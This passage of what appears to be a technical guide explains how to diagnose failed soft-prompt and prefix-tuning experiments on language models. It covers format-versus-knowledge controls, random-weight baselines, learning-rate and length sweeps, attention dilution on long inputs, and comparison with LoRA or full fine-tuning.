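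Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, uses soft prompts of ten virtual tokens to separate a model's knowledge from its ability to answer in the required format. A model might have learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra but be marked wrong because it writes a paragraph when the test expects a single letter. If a soft prompt teaches the format, the remaining errors are more likely to come from missing knowledge. This separation could also help to interpret Le Bellier's cultural experiments, where soft prompts trained on one culture improved answers about others.

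Even ten virtual tokens may teach more than the format, because their trained numbers could also store something about the subject, such as which answer is most common. Testing on questions about facts that don't occur in the training data reduces this risk, and so does comparing the soft prompt with one trained on a different subject in the same format.

Another useful control is to train the same kind of prefix on a model with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefix tuning to test what information GPT-2 contains. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the prefix did barely better than always giving the most common answer, so the much better results with the trained model must have depended on its pretraining. In the coin experiment, however, soft prompts made a random transformer predict quite well, so the control is worth running for each new task.

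### Telling an unreachable target from a poor training run

The training loss is the first thing to check after a failure. If it has fallen a lot but the behaviour hasn't changed, the objective may be rewarding the wrong thing, as with the courteous assistant. If the loss has hardly fallen, either the training went badly or the soft prompt can't fit the examples. Trying several seeds and several learning rates, each ten times the last, helps to show which. If some runs succeed, a soft prompt can reach the target. For instance, the smaller Llama judge failed to learn the bias ratings from random starting values but improved when its soft prompt started from a sentence.

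A written instruction is a good test of whether a soft prompt can produce a behaviour. Petrov and colleagues note that every text prompt corresponds to a soft prompt whose virtual tokens are the embeddings of the text's tokens. If a 20-token instruction produces the behaviour, a soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens in the same position can produce it too. If a trained soft prompt of that length does worse, the cause must be poor training, a poor objective or overfitting. Starting training from the instruction's embeddings and keeping the version that does best on held-out examples would normally avoid this.

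It also helps to run the same training program on a behaviour that should be easy, such as answering in French. The single coin served as this check for Genewein and colleagues. If the program can't produce the easy behaviour either, it probably contains a mistake, and the failure on the harder behaviour is only weak evidence that a soft prompt can't produce it.

The next step is to try a very small training set. If a soft prompt can't fit even two or three examples after a proper learning-rate search, it may have hit a limit like the one in the two-example theorem. Fitting a few examples doesn't show that the behaviour will generalise, but it rules out the simplest kind of impossibility. If the soft prompt fits ten examples but not a thousand, it may need more virtual tokens.

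A soft prompt's length is easy to vary, and testing several lengths is more informative than testing one. If the behaviour keeps improving from 10 to 20 to 50 virtual tokens, the soft prompt was too short. If it levels off below the target, more tokens are unlikely to help. No single length suits every task. Li and Liang found that performance with prefixes rose up to a length of 200 for summarising texts but only up to 10 for describing tables in words.

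Sorting the test results by input length can show whether the soft prompt is losing its share of attention. If it works on inputs of 50 tokens but not on inputs of 5,000, a soft prompt can produce the behaviour, and the problem may be that α is too small on long inputs. Training on long inputs as well, or adding virtual tokens, might then help. If the soft prompt fails equally at every length, the problem is probably something else.

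If prompt tuning fails, prefix tuning is another option before changing the model's weights, because it can do everything prompt tuning can and more. Li and Liang found that performance dropped significantly when they trained vectors only at the input layer rather than at every layer. If prefix tuning succeeds where prompt tuning failed, any conclusion from the failure should apply only to soft prompts at the input layer. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the extra vectors may only have made training easier.

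When a soft prompt fails, the most informative comparison is to train the model's weights on the same examples with the same loss. If LoRA or full fine-tuning succeeds, the examples contain enough information and the objective leads to the wanted behaviour, so the failure comes from the soft prompt's limits or from how it was trained. Each method needs its own learning-rate search, or the comparison can be unfair, as with the safety comparison between soft prompts and LoRA. If soft prompts still fail across several seeds, initialisations and lengths, a real limit is likely, as with the mixture of two coins.

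If training the weights fails too, the soft prompt may not be the problem. The examples could be too few or contradictory, the loss could reward something other than the intended behaviour, or the model could be too small for the task. Checking the examples and the loss is then a better use of time than training more soft prompts.
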